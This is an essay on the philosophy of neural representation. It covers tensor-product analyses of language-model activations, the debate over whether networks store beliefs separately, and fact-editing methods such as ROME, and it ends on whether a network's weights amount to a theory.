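|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
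| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional (letters before, letters after) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 21 |
| Neighbours on each side | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

The null hypothesis is a bag of words, in which the network records which letters occur but not where. In ten networks of one type trained to reverse lists, the bidirectional scheme reproduced the correct output at least 99.98 per cent of the time. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did badly, which makes sense for a network that has to start from the end. Across four types of network and three tasks, bidirectional roles averaged above 99 per cent in every combination but one, where they averaged 97.3 per cent. The bag of words failed throughout these tests, but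 it did much better on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task for which the original order is irrelevant.

These successes are meaningful because a tensor product model is quite rigid and can't fit just anything. Replacing one element with another in a given position has to shift the vector by the same amount, whatever the other elements are. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested a consequence of this on similar networks. Subtracting the vector for the list 3 1 0 from the vector for 2 1 7, then adding the vector for 3 5 0, should give a vector close to the one for 2 5 7. The predicted list was the closest match 99.2 per cent of the time. The number of adjustable values doesn't explain the results either, since the scheme based on neighbours has by far the most roles and always did worse than the bidirectional one.

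### Language models

A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so McCoy and colleagues had to decide which vector might encode a sentence. They chose the one at the full stop, the earliest point at which the model has processed the whole sentence. They studied seven open models, from GPT-2-XL, released in 2019, to the much larger Gemma-3-27b. For each model, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector alone. On sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoders were always right, both with the model's own vectors and with those DISCOVER produced using subject, verb and object as roles.

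For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on syntax, so the vector at the full stop seems to encode mainly word order. The decoder also did better with DISCOVER's idealised vectors than with the real ones it was trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 96 per cent of sentences from the idealised vectors and 71 per cent from the model's own. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors have a symbolic structure with noise in it, which DISCOVER removes, and they count this as evidence for limitivism. The decoder must rely on something like that structure, or it couldn't read the idealised vectors. But the comparison slightly favours DISCOVER, which builds each vector from the actual words of the sentence, while the model's vector at the full stop may have lost some of them. The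 gap could therefore reflect lost words as well as imprecision.

Zhang and McCoy measured how much of the variation in such vectors a tensor product model accounts for. The share was over 60 per cent in three language models, and over 90 per cent in models built to produce a single vector for a whole text. They suggest that training never pushed the full stop's vector to summarise the sentence. Much of what it contains may therefore be unrelated to who did what to whom. The paper also gives a reason why simple probes work. A linear probe for a sentence's subject does the same arithmetic as unbinding, and Zhang and McCoy could write down working probes from the fitted equation, with accuracy comparable to probes trained in the usual way.

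McCoy and colleagues had trained the full-stop decoders themselves, so those results don't show that a language model uses the structure. To test whether one does, they examined GPT-OSS-20b's own answers on six tasks: arithmetic with two operations, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence (into the passive, into the present tense and into a question). For the whole of each new problem, they replaced the model's vectors at all 25 layers with vectors computed from the equation, keeping the originals only for the fixed instructions before it.

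The best roles were specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list called x" or "adjective modifying the object". Letting each token's vector encode the earlier tokens as well as its own also mattered. GPT-OSS's largest loss of accuracy with these roles was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic. Its normal accuracy ranges from 76 per cent on syllogisms to above 96 per cent on most of the other tasks. In the three rewriting tasks, roles based on word order alone did almost as well, so the replacement test is only weak evidence for grammatical roles over linear ones in those tasks.

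### Editing one part at a time

If a vector is a sum of bound pairs, a researcher should be able to change one pair without changing the rest. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then continue as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective like this worked 98 per cent of the time. In arithmetic, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34, and these edits worked about as often. Across 31 types of edit, the mean success rate was 90.3 per cent.

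These causal interventions are stronger evidence than the replacements, because they show that the model responds to the parts separately. Editing the vector at a word was nearly enough to change which word fills that position, but moving a word to a new position also required editing the vectors of later tokens. A word's identity seems to be fairly local in GPT-OSS, while the structure of the sentence is spread across many tokens.

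To test whether the edits changed grammatical structure or only word order, the researchers compared pairs of edits that made the same change in order but different changes in grammar. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from the fifth word to the eighth, and from a phrase describing the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same shift in position moves it from the object to a phrase describing the object. If only order mattered, each edit would work on the other sentence. Edits succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time on the sentences they were made for. Swapped edits usually failed, although they worked between 38 and 61 per cent of the time in a few conditions with relative clauses. GPT-OSS appears to use grammatical structure for these edits, combined with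 word order in some constructions.

### Parts or memorised pairs?

None of this rules out the shortcut that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. A network might have unrelated codes for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", and DISCOVER could fit both by memorising them. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when fitting DISCOVER. In one experiment, they fitted it to lists that never had the letter C in third place, then tested it on lists that did. DISCOVER can succeed only if the network's code for C in third place is predictable from its codes for C in other places and for other letters in third place.

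DISCOVER had to beat a demanding baseline. If a list contains three unfamiliar pairs, a method with no information about them could still put the familiar letters in place and guess how to arrange the other three. It would be right one time in six, or 1/*n*! of the time for *n* unfamiliar pairs. DISCOVER clearly beat this baseline for nearly all the letter-list networks, for all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. On an artificial network built with an unrelated code for each pair, DISCOVER reproduced the familiar pairs and failed completely on the new ones, as it should.

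The result often depended on a penalty that discourages DISCOVER from using more dimensions than it needs. In preliminary tests on three language models, accuracy on unfamiliar pairs was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. With enough dimensions, DISCOVER can learn a separate code for every pair, even when the network has a common scheme. The penalty makes this harder, but it can't create a common scheme in a network that lacks one. Arithmetic was an exception. Even with the penalty, accuracy in the preliminary test was 43 per cent on problems with two unfamiliar pairs, below the baseline of 50. Networks can learn procedures for arithmetic that look nothing like the ones taught in school, so digits and their places may be the wrong parts to look for.

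### Which position does this support?

The experiments count against eliminativism about these tasks. A description in terms of words and roles predicts what GPT-OSS will do and lets researchers change its behavior in detail, which folklore could not do. I find the evidence for choosing between the other two positions weaker than McCoy and colleagues do.

They argue that a success rate of 90.3 per cent is too low for a network that implements symbols exactly. But an edit can also fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or because the fitted equation is imperfect. A better set of roles might eliminate the failures, and implementationalists could then cite the result as support. Limitivism is the more natural reading of the data so far, and the case for it would be stronger if someone showed that the remaining errors follow from how the network works.

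The method has other limits. The experimenters supply the roles, so DISCOVER tests a structure someone has already thought of. An earlier version could propose its own roles, but McCoy and colleagues chose not to use that feature here. A successful fit also shows only that the proposed structure is rich enough. If a network uses left-to-right positions, bidirectional roles would fit it just as well, because they contain the same information and more. A successful fit also doesn't distinguish tensor products from related binding schemes, since the equation covers all the major ones as special cases.

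The tasks are also narrow: a short conventional program could do any of them perfectly, and the sentences come from templates. Most ordinary language mixes regular structure with idiom and probability, and symbolic programs have never handled that mixture well. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves give "kicked the bucket" as an example of a phrase whose meaning doesn't come from its parts.

DISCOVER also does not show how a network produces these vectors. Transformers don't normally compute tensor products, and McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. They cite other studies that examine the process, including Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) on how transformers learn to bind variables in programs, and Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2026) on how language models retrieve entities that a text links.

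### Structure without reliable generalisation

Neural networks often mishandle familiar words in new positions, which they shouldn't do if they encode sentences in reusable parts. McCoy and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and Linzen (2020), who trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that people never have this kind of gap.

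In 1991 Jeffrey Elman trained a network on sentences that used a vocabulary of 23 words, and it learned to predict which words could grammatically come next, even across relative clauses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Gary Marcus objected that such networks could not extend this ability to new words and so had not learned abstract rules, while Steven Phillips replied that classical systems did no better.

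The test on hidden pairs doesn't contradict Kim and Linzen's result, because McCoy and colleagues hid the pairs only from DISCOVER. The networks had been trained on them. A network may develop orderly codes for the combinations in its training data but not for others. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, an early system that stores one vector per word in a table. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result close to the vector for "queen". But if "queen" had been missing from the training text, nothing in the system would have put its vector in the right place.

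Large language models are trained on so much text that it probably includes most common words in most positions, which makes such gaps harder to notice. The models still differ from a Prolog program, where `chase(X, Y)` accepts any two names as soon as someone writes the rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted systematicity to follow from the design of the system. In the networks that McCoy and colleagues studied, it comes from training on text produced by people with systematic minds, and it may be only as extensive as that training has made it.

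## Is each fact stored separately in the weights?

The vectors that McCoy and colleagues edited in GPT-OSS are activations, which exist only while the model processes a sentence. Whatever the model knows about Paris when it isn't running must be stored in its weights, and we can infer little about how the weights are arranged from orderly activations. In the Prolog program, deleting one line removes the fact about Paris. Long before language models existed, philosophers asked whether anything in a neural network corresponds to that line, because they wanted to know whether people have beliefs.

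### The belief that dogs have fur

In everyday life we treat beliefs as separate things. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, we assume there is a fact about whether he reasoned from the first belief, the second or both.

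In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) called this assumption propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs are functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain or lose them one at a time. Each belief also has a meaning and can cause other beliefs and behaviour. They argued that nothing in a neural network fits this description if information is widely distributed over the weights, no hidden unit has a natural reading as a symbol, and the network's builders offer it as a theory of thinking itself, not of the machinery that thinking runs on.

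To illustrate, they trained a tiny network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). It has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. Eight of the inputs encode the subject and the other eight encode what the proposition says about it:

| Subject | Code | Predicate | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 11000011 | have fur | 00001111 |
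| Cats | 11001100 | have legs | 00111100 |
| Fish | 11110000 | have gills | 00000011 |

Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

The trained network consists of 73 numbers: 64 weights from the inputs to the hidden units, 4 from the hidden units to the output, and 5 biases (constants that each hidden and output unit adds to its sum). An input of 0 contributes nothing, so "Dogs have fur", which switches on eight inputs, uses 32 of the 64 input weights. "Fish have gills" has a different subject and predicate, but 16 of the 24 input weights it uses are also used for "Dogs have fur".

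Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no separate part of the network stores the belief that dogs have fur. Each proposition depends on many weights, each of which also helps store many other propositions, so they thought it made no sense to ask whether that belief played a role when the network judged a different proposition.

Network B was trained on the same 16 propositions as Network A, plus "Fish have eggs". In a knowledge base, the extra fact would be an extra line. The weights of Networks A and B differ throughout, and no identifiable group of those differences represents the added belief. The comparison also supports an argument about everyday psychology, which treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group that general laws can describe. Networks A and B both contain that information, as would any number of networks trained on slightly more or fewer propositions,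 but these networks have no feature in common that a theory of weights and units could describe.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if networks like these are the right account of human memory, then beliefs do not exist, any more than caloric does. They did not try to show that the networks are the right account.

Some critics proposed that the belief is the pattern of activation in the four hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" is (21, 75, 73, 12). The reply was that an activation pattern disappears with its input, whereas people hold beliefs for years, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials. Other critics identified the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But the same weights underlie all of these dispositions, so it is not obvious how one could be active while another is inactive, as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs.

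Ramsey and colleagues could not rule out the objection that a network might store its propositions separately under some scheme that nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, and a casual look at the memory would not reveal where it is, yet the program can delete that sentence and no other. They conceded that discovering such a scheme in a network would seriously undermine their argument, and left it to critics to show that this was likely.

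### Causes without separate parts

Andy Clark thought that a belief could cause an action without being a separate part of the system. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would have dialled even without the belief that cats have fur. On Clark's proposal, this difference makes the belief about the crash, and not the one about cats, a cause of the call, however thoroughly the weights mix the two.

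Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replied using the Clouseau example. Suppose Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test then counts the train belief as having no causal role, although Clouseau reasoned from it. Clark later took the more radical position that everyday psychology need not treat beliefs as straightforward causes at all, as Stich (1994) describes in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*.

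The Clouseau case is also a problem for experiments on networks. If a model has two routes to an answer, disabling one may not change the answer. A researcher can disable both and restore them one at a time to show that each route is enough by itself, but this doesn't show which one the model normally uses.

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel answered with a network of their own, presenting it as what they called a concrete counterexample. A single representation can be added to or deleted from this very simple distributed network, even though the representation is spread over the network. Ramsey objected that no feature of their model is both truly distributed and really discrete.

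Ramsey and his co-authors argued that because no discrete part of the network represents a given proposition, the proposition's representation has no causal role. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, pointed out that this follows only if spread-out things cannot be causes, and that they gave no argument for this. Egan compared such a representation to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in molecular genetics although the chemical structure that realises it may not form a distinct unit in biochemistry.

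Egan's reply seems right as a defence of human beliefs. It also makes the engineering question more precise. A belief can have separate effects without being stored in a separate place, so the question is whether someone can change what a network does with one fact and leave the rest alone. This was hard to study usefully in a network with 73 numbers and 16 propositions, but researchers can test it experimentally in language models.

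### Feed-forward layers as memories

Early work looked for facts in the feed-forward blocks, which contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed reading these blocks as memories, in which each neuron's input vector *k* is a key and its output vector *v* is the value stored under it. Such a memory returns a blend of all the values whose keys match the input to some degree, rather than a single entry as a dictionary would.

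Geva and her co-authors examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 passages that most activated each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, for example to passages ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more to meaning, for example to passages about television shows or passages saying that one thing is part of another.

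To interpret the values, the researchers converted each one into a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, for up to 3.5 per cent of values, the top-ranked word was the one that followed the passage that activated the corresponding key most strongly. This rate is far above chance (0.0004 per cent), but most values had no such match.

The patterns are also not facts themselves. A neuron that responds to the topic "television shows" could contribute to thousands of facts. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every individual neuron. The exceptions often involved common words like "of" or very short inputs, which suggests that individual neurons store some frequent continuations whole. Otherwise, the layer combines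 the contributions of its neurons to produce an answer, much as Network A does.

### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as the Space Needle, "is located in" and Seattle. To find where a model recalls the object, they developed causal tracing, which compares three runs on the same prompt:

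1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

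If the probability of "Seattle" is 30 per cent in the clean run, 5 per cent in the corrupted run and 17 per cent in the restored run, the total effect of the noise is 25 percentage points and the restored vector's indirect effect is 12 points. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows which vectors are enough to bring the answer back.

The average total effect was 18.6 points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points on average. The contribution of the feed-forward blocks at that token peaked at 6.6 points, and that of attention at 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and output the subject's properties, which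 attention then carries to the position where the model makes its prediction.

### Rewriting it

To test this hypothesis, they tried to write new facts into one block. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), works on the matrix *W* that turns the neurons' activations into the block's output. It treats the whole pattern of neuron activations as a key, so a key here belongs to a subject and not to a single neuron. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME does the following:

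1. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the neuron activations at the last token. The average is the key *k*\*.
2. It searches for an output vector *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block produces it at that token. The search penalises vectors that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
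3. It changes *W* so that *k*\* now yields *v*\*, with as little disturbance as possible to the outputs for other keys.

The last step has an exact solution:

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the output the researchers want and the current output. *C* measures how keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text, and using it reduces the change along directions that many other keys use.

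A small example, in which *C* is simply the identity matrix and drops out, shows when this can work. Let the key for the Space Needle be (1, 0), its present output (2, 0) for Seattle, and the desired output (0, 2) for Paris. The difference is (−2, 2), and the matrix to add is

```
-2  0
 2  0
```

A subject with the key (0, 1) gets the same output as before, because the added matrix turns its key into zeros. A subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) has a key that overlaps with the Space Needle's, so its output shifts by (−1.2, 1.2), more than halfway towards Paris. How separately the matrix can hold a fact therefore depends on how distinct the subject's key is from the others, not on how many weights the edit changes. A real edit of this kind may change every weight in the matrix.

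The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify which layer someone has edited. Anyone who has kept the matrix can subtract it to restore the model exactly. An inserted fact therefore has its own separate item in the weights, which is spread over a whole matrix but can be removed in one step, roughly as Forster and Saidel said was possible.

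Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements that the model initially considered unlikely. They measured how often the model came to prefer the new object to the old one, on the original prompt and on paraphrases. They also measured how often it still preferred the right object for similar subjects that the edit should not touch:

| GPT-2 XL | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
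|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training on the new fact | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Altering selected "knowledge neurons" | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, the same mistake it had made before the edit. Scores on similar subjects fell by less than 3 points. The method that picks out individual neurons did poorly, which fits Geva and her co-authors' finding that many neurons combine in each output.

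The results have limits that matter for modularity. The test counts an edit as a success if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about which city the Space Needle is in does not change its answer about that city's landmark, which needs a second edit, although a belief about where the Space Needle is should affect both answers. A later section covers whether edits spread to related facts. ROME also changed only one fact at a time, in models that are now considered small.

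### Did the edit find the fact?

Causal tracing pointed to the middle layers and ROME worked best there, so each result seemed to confirm the other. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this on individual facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where the tracing effect for that fact is strongest. They found almost no such relation. The choice of layer made a large difference to how well edits worked, but adding the tracing result for the particular fact barely improved predictions of an edit's success.

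ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 by default because tracing effects averaged over many facts are high around there. Editing at layer 6 works well even for facts whose own tracing effects peak elsewhere, which the averages had hidden. Researchers have nevertheless continued to choose layers by tracing. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports that tracing favours the first layer of its two-layer toy model, and so edits that layer.

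The two findings are compatible. Each layer adds its output to a vector that later layers read, so a strong enough addition at any suitable point can override what the other layers contribute. An edit shows that a layer can supply the new answer, but the old answer may have come from somewhere else or from several layers together. Meng and his co-authors had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one of those layers is poor evidence of where training stored the original fact.

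Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis have to do with Knowledge?*, doubted that such methods find knowledge at all. They used the methods to edit grammatical behaviour, such as whether a model matches "this" and "these" to singular and plural nouns, and found that grammar responded much as facts did. Edited facts also often failed to carry over when the researchers reversed the statement or used a synonym. They concluded that the feed-forward weights store complex but interpretable patterns in how words occur together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

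The failures with synonyms and reversals are the stronger part of this argument, since someone who believes something should recognise it in other words. The result on grammar is weaker evidence because a knowledge base can hold rules of grammar and facts about cities in the same format, and deleting both with one tool would not be evidence against either being stored there.

### Readable neurons, shared facts

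The argument about Network A also depended on the assumption that single hidden units have no particular meaning, which now looks weak for large language models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that a model's existing neurons are almost as easy to interpret as the features that researchers extract with a second network. The findings of Cammarata and of Shone and Dunlap, from October and November 2026, suggest the same.

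If those findings hold for other models, many hidden units do have the "comfortable symbolic interpretation" that Ramsey and his co-authors said their networks lacked. But a symbol is only part of a belief. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron serves unrelated facts, much as the word "john" might appear in many lines of a Prolog program. In such a program, each fact is separate because it has its own line joining "john" to something else. No single neuron seems to play the role of that line, since many neurons usually have to be altered to make a model get one fact wrong. A network can therefore have interpretable units and still store its facts in shared ones, a combination that nobody in the 1990 debate had much reason to consider.

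### How much a parameter can hold

Network A stores 16 true-or-false answers, or at most 16 bits, in 73 numbers, which is about a fifth of a bit per number. Language models can store much more per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in the part of *Physics of Language Models* on knowledge capacity, trained models on biographies of invented people. They generated details such as birth dates and employers at random, so they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter after seeing it 100 times.

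Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and measured how much the model shortened the description of its training data. Their figure is for how much raw data a model can absorb, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted what a model had learned about people's attributes, not the sentences that state them.

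At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Storing a birthday as one of 365 days takes about 8.5 bits, the capacity of four or five parameters. But this capacity is an average over the whole model, so it doesn't imply that any particular four or five parameters contain the birthday. Similarly, the size of a full disk doesn't indicate whether each file is stored in one piece.

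Allen-Zhu and Li's work on how models store and extract knowledge bears more directly on how facts are laid out in the weights. They trained a model on one biography of each person, never reworded, and then taught it to answer questions about half of the people. It could recite the biographies of the other half but failed on most questions about them. When the training data instead included several biographies of each person, with varied wording and sentence order, accuracy on questions about the other half rose from around 10 per cent to over 95.

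Probes of the model's activations suggested why. After training on varied biographies, a person's attributes could be decoded at the person's name, but after training on one wording, they mostly could be decoded only just before the words that state them. The model had in effect learned to continue a particular text, so its output for the birth date depended on the sentences before it.

This helps explain why ROME works with keys taken from a subject's name. The Space Needle appears in many different sentences on the web, so its name is the only reliable cue to its city, and training links the city to the name. A fact that appeared in only one training document may have no such key. Changing what the name retrieves could then leave the original fact intact, and the model could still produce it when someone quotes the document.

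### Dividing the weights themselves

All these methods begin with a fact or a neuron that the researcher has chosen. Parameter decomposition instead begins with the weights and looks for a natural way to divide them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) wrote a network's weights as a sum of components, each with a value for every weight in the network. They trained the components to add up to the original weights, to reproduce the network's output on any one input using only a few components, and to each be as simple as possible.

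In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the method easier to scale by splitting each matrix into rank-one pieces, the same form as a ROME edit. For every input, a helper network estimates which pieces matter. Training then shrinks the others by random amounts and penalises the decomposition if the output changes. A piece counts as unused only if the output stays the same when that piece is removed along with many different combinations of the others. This partly addresses the difficulty about Clouseau, because a backup route that could take over will sometimes be missing too.

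The networks in both papers were small, and the researchers had mostly built them so that they knew the right answer in advance. In those cases, the method recovered mechanisms that shared weights. The method searches directly for the hidden scheme that Ramsey and his co-authors admitted would undermine their case, and these results show that mechanisms can be cleanly separated even when they share weights.

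Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, divided the weights of real language models more coarsely. They sorted directions in the weights by curvature, meaning how sharply the model's errors rise, averaged over a large body of text, as the weights move in that direction. Directions that much of the text relies on have high curvature. Removing the low-curvature directions largely stopped the models from reciting training passages. It also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts from memory, while logical reasoning and answering from a supplied text held up well. Facts as a class thus depend on somewhat different directions from those that support reasoning, but this does not show that each fact has its own direction.

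### Which facts come apart

Propositional modularity bundles several claims, and the evidence supports them unevenly. Language models can gain or lose some single facts with little effect on similar ones, as ROME's figures show. The causal role of a stored fact is harder to establish, because an edit can succeed without touching whatever produced the original answer. Meaning is the weakest point, since what an edit changes is often a one-way link from a name to a word. (Céline Budding has nevertheless drawn on ROME to argue that language models may have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, an argument that belongs to the question of whether weights can be a theory.)

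Facts probably come closest to being stored separately when they link a distinctive name to an attribute and the training text repeats them in many wordings. Almost all the editing experiments use facts of this kind. Meng and colleagues say they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. There is less reason to expect separate storage for these kinds of knowledge, because a skill such as comparing numbers is used to answer many different questions.

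"Dogs have fur" is a difficult case for the same reason. Network A correctly answered that cats have legs and do not have scales, although neither proposition was in its training data. It had learned what dogs and cats have in common, and removing only "Cats have legs" would mean working against everything that supports it. In a language model too, generalisations about familiar kinds of thing are supported by much else that the model has learned. Henry's belief about the car keys has hardly any such support, but a language model would normally get that fact from its prompt, where anyone can delete the sentence that states it.

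## What would make a set of weights a theory?

For a network to have a theory, some of what its weights hold would have to account for the rest. Researchers would not have shown this even if they could find and remove every fact in the weights one at a time. A telephone directory also contains thousands of separate facts, and a clerk can delete any one without changing the others, but nobody would call it a theory of the city's population.

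### Two claims that sound alike

People who call a network a theory may mean either that scientists can use it as a theory of something else, such as human memory, or that the network has a theory of its own subject. Either can be true without the other. If a small network forgets word lists much as people do, a psychologist might propose it as a theory of memory, even though it contains no information about memory. A network that forecasts the weather might have a good theory of the atmosphere even if no meteorologist offers it as one.

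In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, the psychologist Christopher Green doubted that networks could serve scientists as theories. He contrasted them with Mendel's account of heredity, in which each gene explained a particular trait, even though Mendel never saw a gene. Green thought there is probably no particular reason for a network to have, say, unit 123, and that the network would probably do just as well without it. He imagined a historian who trains a network with 72 hidden units to predict the outcomes of political uprisings from data on factors such as the economy and public morale. The predictions are excellent, but the historian cannot say what the 72 units stand for and has learned very little about revolutions. The only solution Green saw was to treat the units as literal neurons. Modellers would then have to respect biology, but a network's units routinely excite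 some units and inhibit others, which few neurons in the mammalian brain do.

Researchers can now interpret many of the units in language models, so unit 123 may have an identifiable function after all. But if the historian learned about revolutions by interpreting his network's units, his theory would be the resulting statements about leaders, parties and grievances, not the weights.

The same dispute has returned over language. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that large language models should count as genuine theories of language. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors objected that year that such models can learn real languages and humanly impossible ones with equal ease. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on scrambled and otherwise unnatural versions of English. The models learned these less easily than English itself, which is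 some evidence that language models resemble human learners. It doesn't settle whether a model has a theory of grammar, let alone of the cities and animals its sentences are about.

### Sentences and what follows from them

In logic, a theory is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it, so the Prolog program's theory is its three lines and their consequences. A language model has no stored sentences, but a researcher could ask it whether a sentence is true and record the probability of "yes" as the next word. (The probability that the model would write the sentence unprompted is much smaller, because it also depends on the sentence's length and topic.) Let *T* be the set of sentences for which the probability of "yes" is at least *t*, and let *t* be 0.95.

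*T* is not closed under deduction, even if the model's probabilities are entirely consistent with one another. Suppose *T* contains 100 independent sentences, each with a probability of 0.99. The conjunction of all 100 follows from them, but its probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Even a conjunction of six is excluded, because five sentences have a joint probability of 0.951 and adding a sixth lowers it to 0.941, which is below *t*. Lowering *t* only makes room for somewhat longer conjunctions. Raising it to 1 empties the set, because softmax gives every word in the vocabulary a probability above zero, which keeps the probability of "yes" below 1.

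Adding the missing consequences by hand makes matters worse. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. The model should assign a probability of 0.99 to "ticket 1 will lose", 0.99 to "ticket 2 will lose" and so on, and nearly 1 to "some ticket will win". All 101 sentences belong to *T*, and together they are contradictory. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. For example, "some ticket will win" implies "some ticket will win or Paris is in Italy". The other 100 sentences imply that no ticket will win, so it follows that Paris is in Italy. A programmer who finds a contradiction in an ordinary knowledge base can look for the mistaken line, but here each sentence is well supported.

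One repair is to keep the probabilities and give up the division into accepted and rejected sentences. An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it matches some probability distribution over the ways the world could be. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation must then add up to 1, and whatever follows from a sentence must be at least as probable as the sentence. In a valid argument, the improbability of the conclusion (1 minus its probability) can't exceed the sum of the premises' improbabilities. A conclusion from five premises at 0.99 therefore has a probability of at least 0.95, but with 100 such premises the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. The lottery also no longer produces a contradiction, since each of the 100 tickets has a 0.01 chance of winning and the chances add up to 1.

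Coherence is a good standard for uncertain reasoning, but it is too strict for a real system. A hundred independent yes-or-no statements combine in about 10³⁰ ways, and a coherent assignment has to fit a distribution over all of them. It must also give probability 1 to every theorem of logic, which brings back the problem that Levesque wanted to avoid. Coherence is also not enough to make something a theory. Someone who treated every statement about geography as a separate coin toss would be coherent but have no theory of geography. A theory has to connect statements, so that evidence for one changes the probability of others.

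Few scientific theories exist as lists of formal sentences. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *What is a scientific theory*, called it "utterly impractical" to write theories as complex as those of pure mathematics in first-order logic, the standard formal language. He found it much simpler to talk about a theory's models, which in logic are the structures the theory is true of. A network's lack of a list of sentences therefore does not by itself disqualify it as a theory.

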